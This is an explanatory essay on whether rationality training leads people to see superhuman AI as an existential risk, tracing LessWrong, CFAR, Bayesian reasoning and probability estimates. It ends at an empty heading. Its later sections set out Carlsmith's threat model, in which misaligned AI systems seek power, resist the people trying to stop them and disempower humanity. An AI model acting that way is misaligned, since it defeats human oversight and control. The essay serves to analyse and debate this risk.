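# Does learning to reason rationally lead people to conclude that superhuman AI is dangerous?

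## What the claim says and where it came from

Some people who study and teach careful reasoning believe that practising it leads people to see superhuman artificial intelligence as dangerous. This view is common in the rationalist community, a network of people around the website LessWrong who study and practise better reasoning, especially with probabilities. Some critics reason in much the same way but conclude that the risk is low. Others think that nobody can assign the risk a meaningful probability, or suspect that members of the community pick up the belief from one another.

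Superhuman AI here means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The danger is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Lost jobs and AI-assisted fraud fall outside that definition, however serious they become. Surveys define both terms differently, so a survey's figures mean little without its definitions.

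The claim combines a normative assertion, that good reasoning from the available evidence supports concern about superhuman AI, with a causal one, that learning to reason well leads people to become concerned. Settling the normative assertion requires evidence and argument about AI, such as how very capable systems behave and whether their makers can control them. Testing the causal assertion requires finding out whether people who learn to reason better change their minds about AI, and whether similar people without that training change theirs just as much.

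Either version could be true without the other. Even if the evidence supports concern, a course in probability might not change its students' opinions of AI, since probability theory contains no facts about AI. If the evidence does not support concern, the course's graduates could still be worried, because their teachers already were or because they were worried when they enrolled.

### How dangerous "dangerous" is

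In these debates, calling superhuman AI "dangerous" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that catastrophe deserves serious attention. A stronger claim is that the probability of catastrophe is several per cent or more, and the strongest is that catastrophe is more likely than not.

To tell these apart, we need the idea of a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1. People in the field call their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe their P(doom), half as a joke. One standard for judging credences is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it rains on about seventy of them. Calibration can't be checked this way for a catastrophe that could happen only once, because there is no series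 of cases to count.

A risk can deserve attention even if it is unlikely, provided the stakes are high enough. This is usually shown with expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If someone puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 1 per cent, the expected loss is 80 million of the about eight billion people alive, not counting anyone not yet born. That person can consistently say that the problem deserves serious work and that AI will very probably never cause extinction, which accepts the weakest reading of "dangerous" and rejects the strongest.

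A large expected loss, however, justifies spending on a remedy only if the remedy makes the loss less likely. One reader expressed a similar reservation in the LessWrong thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, agreeing that existential risk dominates all other considerations in principle but calling the step from principle to practice "very murky".

The Eliezer of that title is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught AI theorist whose essays founded the rationalist community. His public statements vary in strength. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares defend the strongest reading. Years earlier, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that outcomes "are not good by default" but could be made good through hard work that the key actors might have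 no immediate incentive to do. A reader could accept this milder claim and still put the risk at a few per cent.

### Bayes' rule

The piece of mathematics that the community teaches most is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a new piece of evidence should move a credence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is how probable a person thinks a hypothesis is before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is how probable they think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

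A woman in an office without windows thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is raining, which is odds of 1 to 4. A colleague then comes in carrying a wet umbrella. She thinks he would do this on 60 per cent of rainy mornings and on 5 per cent of dry mornings, because a shower had just passed. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 12 gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, so she should now think there is a 75 per cent chance that it is raining.

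Yudkowsky described the theorem to Horgan as a kind of second law of thermodynamics for thinking. He argued that nobody reaches a well-calibrated belief at 99 per cent without good enough priors and strong enough evidence, whether or not they write down a number.

But Bayes' rule does not supply the priors or the likelihood ratios. Suppose two people agree that some finding about AI is five times as probable if catastrophe lies ahead as it is if catastrophe does not. One starts with a credence of 1 per cent in catastrophe (odds of 1 to 99), and the other starts at 20 per cent (1 to 4). After the update, the first is at 5 to 99, just under 5 per cent, and the second is at 5 to 4, about 56 per cent. Both applied the rule correctly, but only the second now thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. So skill with Bayes' rule cannot by itself lead someone to conclude that AI is "dangerous" in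 the strongest sense, because that conclusion also depends heavily on the priors and likelihood ratios they use.

The rule also helps separate the normative and causal versions of the claim. Horgan had called the Singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, and he asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts about the world by psychoanalysing people. He said some people will be escapist whatever the truth about computer science, so their escapism is weak evidence about it (in the terms above, its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

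That is a fair reply, and the same reasoning applies to the worry of people trained in rationality. Their worry is evidence of danger only to the extent that they would worry less if superhuman AI were safe. If they would be just as worried either way, say because their friends were worried, then their worry also has a likelihood ratio near 1.

### Why Yudkowsky taught rationality

Yudkowsky was concerned about AI before he began teaching rationality. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is more than 200 pages long and explains how to design an AI with benevolent goals. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had co-founded, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Around the same time he set up a mailing list called SL4. According to LessWrong's unsigned history page, the people he argued with there frustrated him.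 He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem and failed.

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a new group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early 2009, using his posts from the older blog as its starting material, according to the LessWrong entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Readers call those posts the Sequences because Yudkowsky arranged them in series to be read in order. Most of them deal with evidence, cognitive bias and the difficulty of changing one's mind. The later ones mention AI more often, and a few, such as "Value is Fragile", are directly about the problem of AI goals.

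He gave his reason in March 2009 in the essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, a later version of which is on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote that many causes benefit when rationality spreads, because people need to be slightly more rational than usual to see the case for them. His examples included atheism and the legalisation of marijuana. He called his own institute "an unusually extreme case" and said that after years of getting bogged down, he had turned in frustration to creating rationalists.

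The causal claim was modest in its original form. Yudkowsky treated better reasoning as something that helps people see the case for his project, but he wrote that not all the rationalists he created would take an interest in it, "and that's fine". He also asked the advocates of every cause, including his own, to keep quiet about their causes at times while they taught.

LessWrong's history page gives a somewhat different motive. According to the page, Yudkowsky had returned to AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the skills it requires until there was a culture that could find and train new researchers without him. The two motives are compatible, but only the one in his essay is relevant to the causal claim, because training people who already want to do AI safety research need not change their beliefs about AI.

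In 2011 Yudkowsky gave an interviewer some evidence that the plan was working. He said that people needed ideas such as marginal expected utility to see why the more intuitive option was wrong, and that his institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. The growth may well have been real, but it is weak support for the causal claim, because a popular blog would bring its author's institute new supporters whether it improved their reasoning or merely introduced them to the subject.

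When Yudkowsky was asked in the same interview for the one concept that mattered most, he chose the difference between rationality and rationalisation. He described two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. An honest inquirer lists the signs on the boxes, weighs them, and then writes at the bottom of the page how probable it is that the diamond is in box A. A salesman hired by the owner of box A first writes "box A contains the diamond" at the bottom, then fills the page above with arguments. Yudkowsky said that the salesman's bottom line is already right or wrong before he adds the arguments, and they can't change that. This is a demanding standard for a teacher who reached his own conclusion about AI before the first lesson. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that a teacher may have a conclusion so long as the students get the tools to reject it.

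Some readers were uneasy about the arrangement anyway. One of them, commenting on the early LessWrong post *And say no more of it*, praised the site's stated mission of refining human rationality and wanted the site separated from Yudkowsky's institute for that reason.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

In-person teaching began in 2012, when Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry. CFAR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for residential workshops of four or five days. Salamon had worked on AI risk since 2008, when, by her estimate, the whole field amounted to about five full-time jobs. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) recalls that she took up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion.

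Salamon said in a LessWrong discussion that how much of CFAR's purpose was AI varied by year and by founder. The first short camps, in 2012, took place while CFAR was still legally part of MIRI, and they included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its official programme, but it remained a substantial motive for Salamon. She thinks that Galef and some others did not share this motive. She wanted subjects such as Bayes' rule in the curriculum because she thought people needed them, or would at least find them helpful, for following the AI risk argument. The same motive influenced whom she chose to admit, which is one source of the later objection that CFAR's aims and admissions biased its results.

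Another participant in the discussion disagreed about Bayes. He wrote that he had become convinced of the danger some fifteen years earlier, after reading a short story about postage stamps, when he knew nothing about Bayesian reasoning. He thought the argument was simple, and he had met very clever people who could find no fault in it but still could not take it seriously. His experience is a single case, as is Salamon's belief about what students needed, but it at least shows that the training is not necessary for reaching the conclusion.

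MIRI saw CFAR as useful to its own work. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said that MIRI would hold research workshops and hand over "community growth stuff" to CFAR as far as it could, according to *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript published by the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy. CFAR ran a summer fellows programme for MIRI in July 2015. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* describes the programme as apparently fairly successful at recruiting MIRI staff.

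The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also recommended CFAR for a grant of $111,757 to run a 2016 workshop for 45 promising AI students. In the project summary, published in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016), CFAR argued that even people with very high IQs have biases that are especially likely to distort their judgement on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. CFAR would train the students to think past those biases and afterwards help them to "stay in contact with the alignment issue". Such a programme teaches reasoning and AI alignment together, so if its graduates end up worried about AI, it is hard to know which of the two caused the worry.

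*CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, published in late 2016, officially tied CFAR's work to AI safety. CFAR's staff wrote that they cared a lot about AI safety in particular, and that they believed poor thinking, by individuals and groups, held such work back more than a shortage of people willing to endorse it. CFAR would therefore try to improve the thinking of AI researchers, effective altruists and "rationality geeks", without spreading a viewpoint separately from the reasons for it. The staff called this "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, so that lower scores are better.

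The comments under the announcement offer a little evidence against any sweeping form of the causal claim. A guest who had greatly enjoyed CFAR's workshop that May wrote that they fully supported rationality as a project but were "super skeptical" of much of MIRI's AI work. CFAR had appealed to them partly because it was separate from MIRI, or pretended to be. Another reader agreed that AI safety was important but feared that the new aim would press people to accept the community's consensus instead of thinking the question through for themselves.

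*The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) opened the change in CFAR's aim to public comment. Salamon replied that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and added that she had not yet worked out how to state the aim clearly. By December 2019, Telleen-Lawton (2019) was writing CFAR's newsletter under the heading "Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future".

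Salamon now describes those years with some regret. About 1,900 guests attended a CFAR programme of four and a half days or longer, and from 2012 to 2020 most of the donated money came from people who gave because of AI risk. She writes that she was frightened of AI the whole time, and that she judged which guests were most worth attention largely by whether they might do good safety work in MIRI's style of thinking, give money, or spread the culture. She thinks this also narrowed the community of former guests.

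At the end of 2025 CFAR was running workshops again, with part-time instructors and about two-thirds of the old material. It had held one in November and scheduled another for January 2026 in Austin, Texas. Salamon writes that CFAR no longer aims to recruit people to AI safety work or to persuade them of anything about AI policy, and that she would rather close it than return to the old model. She also acknowledges that CFAR has not tested most of what it teaches in randomised trials.

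## How habits of probabilistic thinking lead toward concern

People who teach Bayes' rule usually teach wider habits of thought too. They tell students to weigh an event's stakes as well as its probability, not to treat the unfamiliar as impossible, to take account now of what they expect to learn later, and to act on what they believe. The argument is that people with these habits will be partway to concern about AI before learning anything technical about it.

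### Weighing the stakes

How much people care about a problem barely depends on its size. Psychologists call this scope neglect, and *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reviews the experiments on it. In one, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to stop birds drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The first group read that 2,000 birds died each year, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. When another study made the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600 times larger, people offered about four times as much to remove it. The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel.

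Calculating expected value corrects this error, because it requires people to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (a person selected for being among the most accurate on short-range questions) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, 0.38 per cent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and 3 per cent to 240 million. Yudkowsky's chapter puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 25 to 50 million and that of the Second World War at 60 million, so even the lower expected loss is comparable to the 1918 pandemic.

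Yudkowsky himself stated a well-known objection to reasoning like this in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In the version quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* entry, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill an absurdly large number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim is almost certain that he is lying, but the stranger can raise the number of threatened deaths faster than the victim can lower the probability. In Yudkowsky's notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding one arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The threat is only one symbol longer, so it doesn't seem much less probable, but the stakes are vastly larger. Multiplying stakes by probability then appears to imply that the victim should pay.

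Almost everyone thinks that paying the mugger would be foolish, but it is hard to say why. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes that some probabilities are too small to count, but concedes that the cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which Pascal hands over his wallet for a minute chance of 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. In Russell's sequel, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. Any rule for reliably refusing the mugger seems to have some other consequence that is hard to accept.

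People who worry about AI don't need to solve that puzzle, because the probabilities they cite are not tiny. A 0.38 per cent chance is about the same as that of getting eight heads in a row from a fair coin, and 3 per cent is about the chance of getting five. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry, people wrongly apply the label to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability.

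This reply works against someone who accepts the forecasters' numbers, but not against someone whose estimate is far lower. One published sceptical estimate put the risk at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million, which comes to 1,600 expected deaths among people now alive. That is comparable to the expected toll of a pandemic only if one also counts the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and then the argument does start to resemble Pascal's mugging.

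A person deciding what to do may also have to weigh tiny probabilities, because the value of an action depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a research programme cuts a risk of 0.38 per cent by a hundredth, to 0.3762 per cent. That would save about 300,000 lives in expectation, but one researcher's or donor's share of the reduction may be very small. And if the programme accidentally speeds up dangerous AI, it could lead to more deaths.

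The EA Forum entry answers the worry about small shares by comparing such work to voting, which people consider reasonable even though a single vote rarely decides an election. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how far this kind of reasoning can be taken. Its mugger, who claims no magic powers, asks Pascal to buy him a pint. He argues from realistic credences about how everyday actions could, with minute probability, affect humanity's long-term future. The comparison with voting seems fair to me only when people know which outcome their action makes more likely. Voters know which candidate their vote helps, but people who fund AI research have to find out whether it makes AI safer, and they can't do that by multiplying probabilities by stakes.

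### Not treating the unfamiliar as impossible

Yudkowsky thinks humanity's survival of every technology it has invented so far is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger from AI than many people assume. People tend to judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. On flood plains, for instance, people refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and they seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees make small floods rarer, but people then take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. Nobody can remember human extinction, so on this account people will tend to underestimate its probability.

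The chapter also gives evidence that people are overconfident in general. Researchers asked participants which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. When participants gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90 per cent of the time. In another experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 43 per cent of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2 per cent should have. In one group, training reduced the share outside the ranges from 34 per cent to 19 per cent, still well above 2 per cent, after its members learned about calibration and saw their own scores.

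Yudkowsky infers from this research that when an expert says "a million to one" without actuarial data or a precise and well-confirmed model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He offers this as a rule of thumb, not an exact conversion. If an expert dismissed the danger from AI as a million-to-one chance, the rule would put the risk at about 5 per cent.

That goes too far, because the participants who gave million-to-one odds were choosing between two answers and would have been right half the time by guessing. A proposed catastrophe doesn't start with a 50 per cent chance of happening. If odds of 20 to 1 against were right for every disaster that experts have dismissed, we would expect about one in twenty to have happened, and far fewer have. The experiments do support distrust of extreme confidence that rests on judgement alone, including the confidence of someone who is sure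 that AI will kill everyone.

Yudkowsky applied the same suspicion to predictions about technology in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he supervised the first one three years later. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so a researcher's sense that AGI is very difficult is weak evidence that it is far off.

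In a survey of researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50 per cent chance within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation could be fully automated, and they gave a 50 per cent chance within 121 years. The two questions describe very similar events, so the 77-year difference suggests that many of the answers did not come from a worked-out view of how AI would progress.

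The essay takes its title from an experiment in which smoke drifts into a room where people are filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people look at one another to see whether there is an emergency, while trying to look calm themselves. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could dispute every sign of it until it arrived. If he is right, people who wait for general agreement before worrying will wait too long.

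These stories deserve some of the suspicion that Yudkowsky teaches. People retell the predictions of Wright and Fermi because they turned out so badly, but rarely retell forecasts of inventions that never came, so the examples that come easily to mind exaggerate how often sceptics are wrong. Yudkowsky has also made the opposite mistake himself. He once said there was a 90 per cent chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018, and in the 2008 chapter he calls that statement "complete gibberish". The fire-alarm essay is also about when AGI will come and says little about how dangerous it would be, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect AGI to arrive suddenly and do no harm.

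Each side can also use the research on biases against the other. One group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, although the combination can't be more probable than the break alone. A sceptic can say that the detail in a story of AI takeover makes it seem more likely in the same way.

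Yudkowsky uses the point to argue against detailed reassurances. If humanity is safe only when five independent things all go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all five go right is about 59 per cent. But if any one of the five would be enough to keep people safe, the chance that all of them fail is one in 100,000. Knowing about the bias isn't enough to determine which case applies to AI.

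### Learning the lesson early

Bayes' rule has a consequence that people on LessWrong call the conservation of expected evidence. A person's credence now should equal the average of the credences they might have after seeing some piece of evidence, weighted by how likely they think each result is. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that in five years they will put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. Their estimate today should be the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. That makes it at least 5 per cent, even if they expect to put the risk at zero in every other case. If they expect to put it at 2 per cent in those cases, their estimate today should be 6 per cent. An estimate of 1 per cent today would be inconsistent with what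 they expect to believe later.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, uses this rule to argue for concern. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI when they tried an impressive new model. That made sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected AI to improve about that much, they should have been worried already.

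Carlsmith explains that the rule allows people to predict which way their own mind will probably change, though some read it as forbidding this. Someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter, should expect to become more confident. The 99 per cent chance of a small rise is balanced by a 1 per cent chance of a very large fall. The rule limits how large a predictable rise can be. Nobody should think there is more than a 50 per cent chance that their credence will double, or more than a 10 per cent chance that it will become ten times as large.

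His main example concerns GPT-6, which was two versions away when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. But while the model is only an abstraction, they may guess that seeing a scary smart GPT-6 would put them at 20 per cent, which gives an estimate of 18 per cent today. If they would in fact jump to 50 per cent on seeing a model they had expected, they were ignoring something they already knew.

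Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In a 2021 report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that people would have built the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 8 per cent, the risk he implicitly expected to assign once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that figure implied. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

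Someone can reasonably be calm now and expect to worry more later. In one example, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8 per cent. They expect to see a sign a mile on if there is no waterfall. There will probably be no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10 per cent. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe could be in the same position. They can predict a rise from 8 to 10 per cent, but a jump to 50 per cent would need evidence they had not expected.

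The argument depends on trusting one's future self. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a fear of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. This person should not raise their estimate beforehand, because the later fear will not come from evidence about the plane. The same applies to a student who expects to come home from a rationality workshop more worried only because the other guests are. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI because he will have more data by then, but he calls this "a judgment call".

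The rule also doesn't favour worry. Carlsmith points out that a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become calmer as the evidence comes in. If an alarming incident would raise someone's credence, then a period when one could have happened but didn't should lower it, at least a little. He once heard a worried colleague say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, and Carlsmith objects that this is "not how it works". He also warns against applying the mathematics too strictly to very small numbers. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10^50 and a second later one in 10^40, having invented both numbers and received no evidence in between.

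### Acting on what one believes

People can accept all of this and carry on as before. Carlsmith says that for years he was intellectually convinced that AI was a serious risk but could not feel it, and that many of the people he met who worked on the problem were the same. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* reports that in the early days of MIRI, people who had planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" when that year came. In the same essay, Yudkowsky borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years and people start thinking about it today.

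People who "take ideas seriously" follow an argument they find sound to its conclusion, however strange, and then change what they do. This habit can change a person's life more than the others, and it is also the most dangerous if the argument is wrong. It can lead someone who sees only a few per cent chance of an AI catastrophe to switch careers.

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, gives the best-known defence of not doing this. Alexander is a psychiatrist and one of the most widely read writers in the rationalist community, so he is criticising it from within. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, until the replies to them won him back. He then read several other cranks and found them all persuasive, though their theories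 contradicted one another, and concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad on ancient history. Since then he has accepted what professors of archaeology say, even when someone shows him an argument against them that he considers brilliant.

Alexander says this is the correct Bayesian response, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose someone gives a strange theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, and an expert advocate could convince them 80 per cent of the time if it were true. If the advocate could convince them just as often when it was false, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and they should stay at 1 per cent. If they were better judges of the subject, and a false theory convinced them only 20 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 4 and they should move to about 4 per cent. So how far an argument should move people depends on how well they can spot bad arguments in that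 field. A general course in reasoning may improve this skill a little, but Alexander's example suggests that much of it is knowledge of the subject.

He thinks that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for most people most of the time, and that it should be the last skill anyone learns. Students who learn it first lose a useful defence against clever people who are wrong. He cites a study that found terrorists were disproportionately well educated, many of them engineers, and speculates that they had never been misled by an argument too sophisticated for them to judge, and so had no reason to distrust arguments. He says even the most rational people he knows don't live by some arguments they can't refute, such as Pascal's mugging.

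The essay gives only limited reason to ignore AI risk, though. Alexander could defer to the archaeologists because they broadly agreed with one another and Velikovsky was an outsider. Someone who wants to defer to experts about AI will find that some of them are worried. In 2023, Carlsmith was already writing about concerned experts who had signed public letters and left their jobs. He advised anyone waiting for such signs to ask how likely they thought the signs were, and to shift their view part of the way in advance.

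Alexander's policy also covers how far an argument should change a belief, but not what to do about the belief that remains. Someone who refuses to be argued above 1 per cent still believes there is a 1 per cent chance, and the stakes matter at that probability too. Alexander accepts that his policy has a drawback. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

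### Why the habits do not produce a number

Yudkowsky's account of how he changed his mind about AI shows the limits of these habits. When he first compared future technologies, he expected more benefit from AI than from anything else and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. He now attributes this to a known bias. When researchers told people about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, they judged its risks to be lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks. His view reversed only after he had worked through the problems "in much greater detail". Knowing about the bias is a reason to assess AI's risks separately from its benefits, but it doesn't show how large those risks are.

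Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent can both multiply correctly, stay open to unprecedented events, expect no large predictable change in their views and act on their beliefs. Carlsmith applies his rule about predictable changes to the most pessimistic people too. Anyone who is 99.99 per cent sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1 per cent chance that they will ever drop to 99 per cent, and he asks whether they really think they are that unlikely to become more hopeful.

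Training in reasoning may even push people who disagree further apart. Yudkowsky reports experiments on gun control and affirmative action in which politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning, because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. He warns that every new bias a person learns about can become another reason to dismiss an opponent, and he asks readers to find the opponent's factual errors before discussing the opponent's psychology. He writes that estimating the yearly chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record. For AI, the corresponding work is to find out what goals very capable systems would have, what they could do to achieve them, and whether anyone could stop them.

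## The argument for catastrophe, premise by premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke those questions into six premises and gave each one a probability. He worries that because power is useful for almost any goal, an AI system that plans well and has the wrong goal would have a reason to gain power over people. He compares this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Such an AI system would work against the people trying to stop it.

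The argument is about what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It plans using a model of the world accurate enough to show what power over people would achieve. These requirements are weaker than those for superhuman AI, because an APS system could be worse than people at many other things.

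Carlsmith's six premises are that by 2070:

1. Timelines: people will be able to build APS systems, and to afford them.
2. Incentives: they will have strong reasons to do so.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures: some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage.
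5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

He gave the premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent. Each figure assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 40 per cent for disempowerment, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power if AI systems have already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas. Because the figures are conditional in this way, he can multiply them:

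0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith finds it especially hard to judge how difficult alignment will be. Developers today search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, and they don't directly control or understand its goals. He therefore expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He is more pessimistic about high-impact failures. He expects that if dangerous systems look useful, the least careful organisations will use them and the others will feel pressure to follow.

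He asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he put low and high estimates into the same formula, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent without revising the six figures in the report. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises is enough to raise the product from 5 to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2.

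### Where the superforecasters disagree

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, asked a group of them to estimate how likely the same six premises were. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the work. The forecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and could revise their answers until a final round in May 2023 (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). The table gives the median answers from that round beside Carlsmith's own from 2021. Each running product is the product of all the answers in its column up to that row.

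| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians imply a 42 per cent chance, twice his figure, that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to build. But unlike him, they expect people to prevent most of the serious failures and contain nearly all of the rest.

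The disempowerment premise accounts for most of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. If the superforecasters had agreed with Carlsmith on that premise alone, the product of their probabilities would have been 1.7 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. The premises about high-impact failures and catastrophe each account for a further factor of about two and a half.

The gap on the last premise comes partly from how "catastrophe" is defined. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, means an event that drastically reduces how good civilisation's future could realistically be. Someone could therefore expect AI systems to take permanent control and still hope to avoid a catastrophe, because the systems might create a good future. If permanent loss of control is itself a catastrophe, the premise is true by definition and the product of the superforecasters' probabilities is about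 0.5 per cent.

Carlsmith replies that sharing power with AI systems may one day be right, but that people should choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them. He also doubts that very intelligent systems would come to share good values. A program whose goal is to lose at chess does not start playing to win as it becomes more capable.

He moved only a little towards the superforecasters after seeing their answers. He had found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and he regards the last premise as an ethical question, on which he has less reason to defer to forecasters.

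### Disaster as the default

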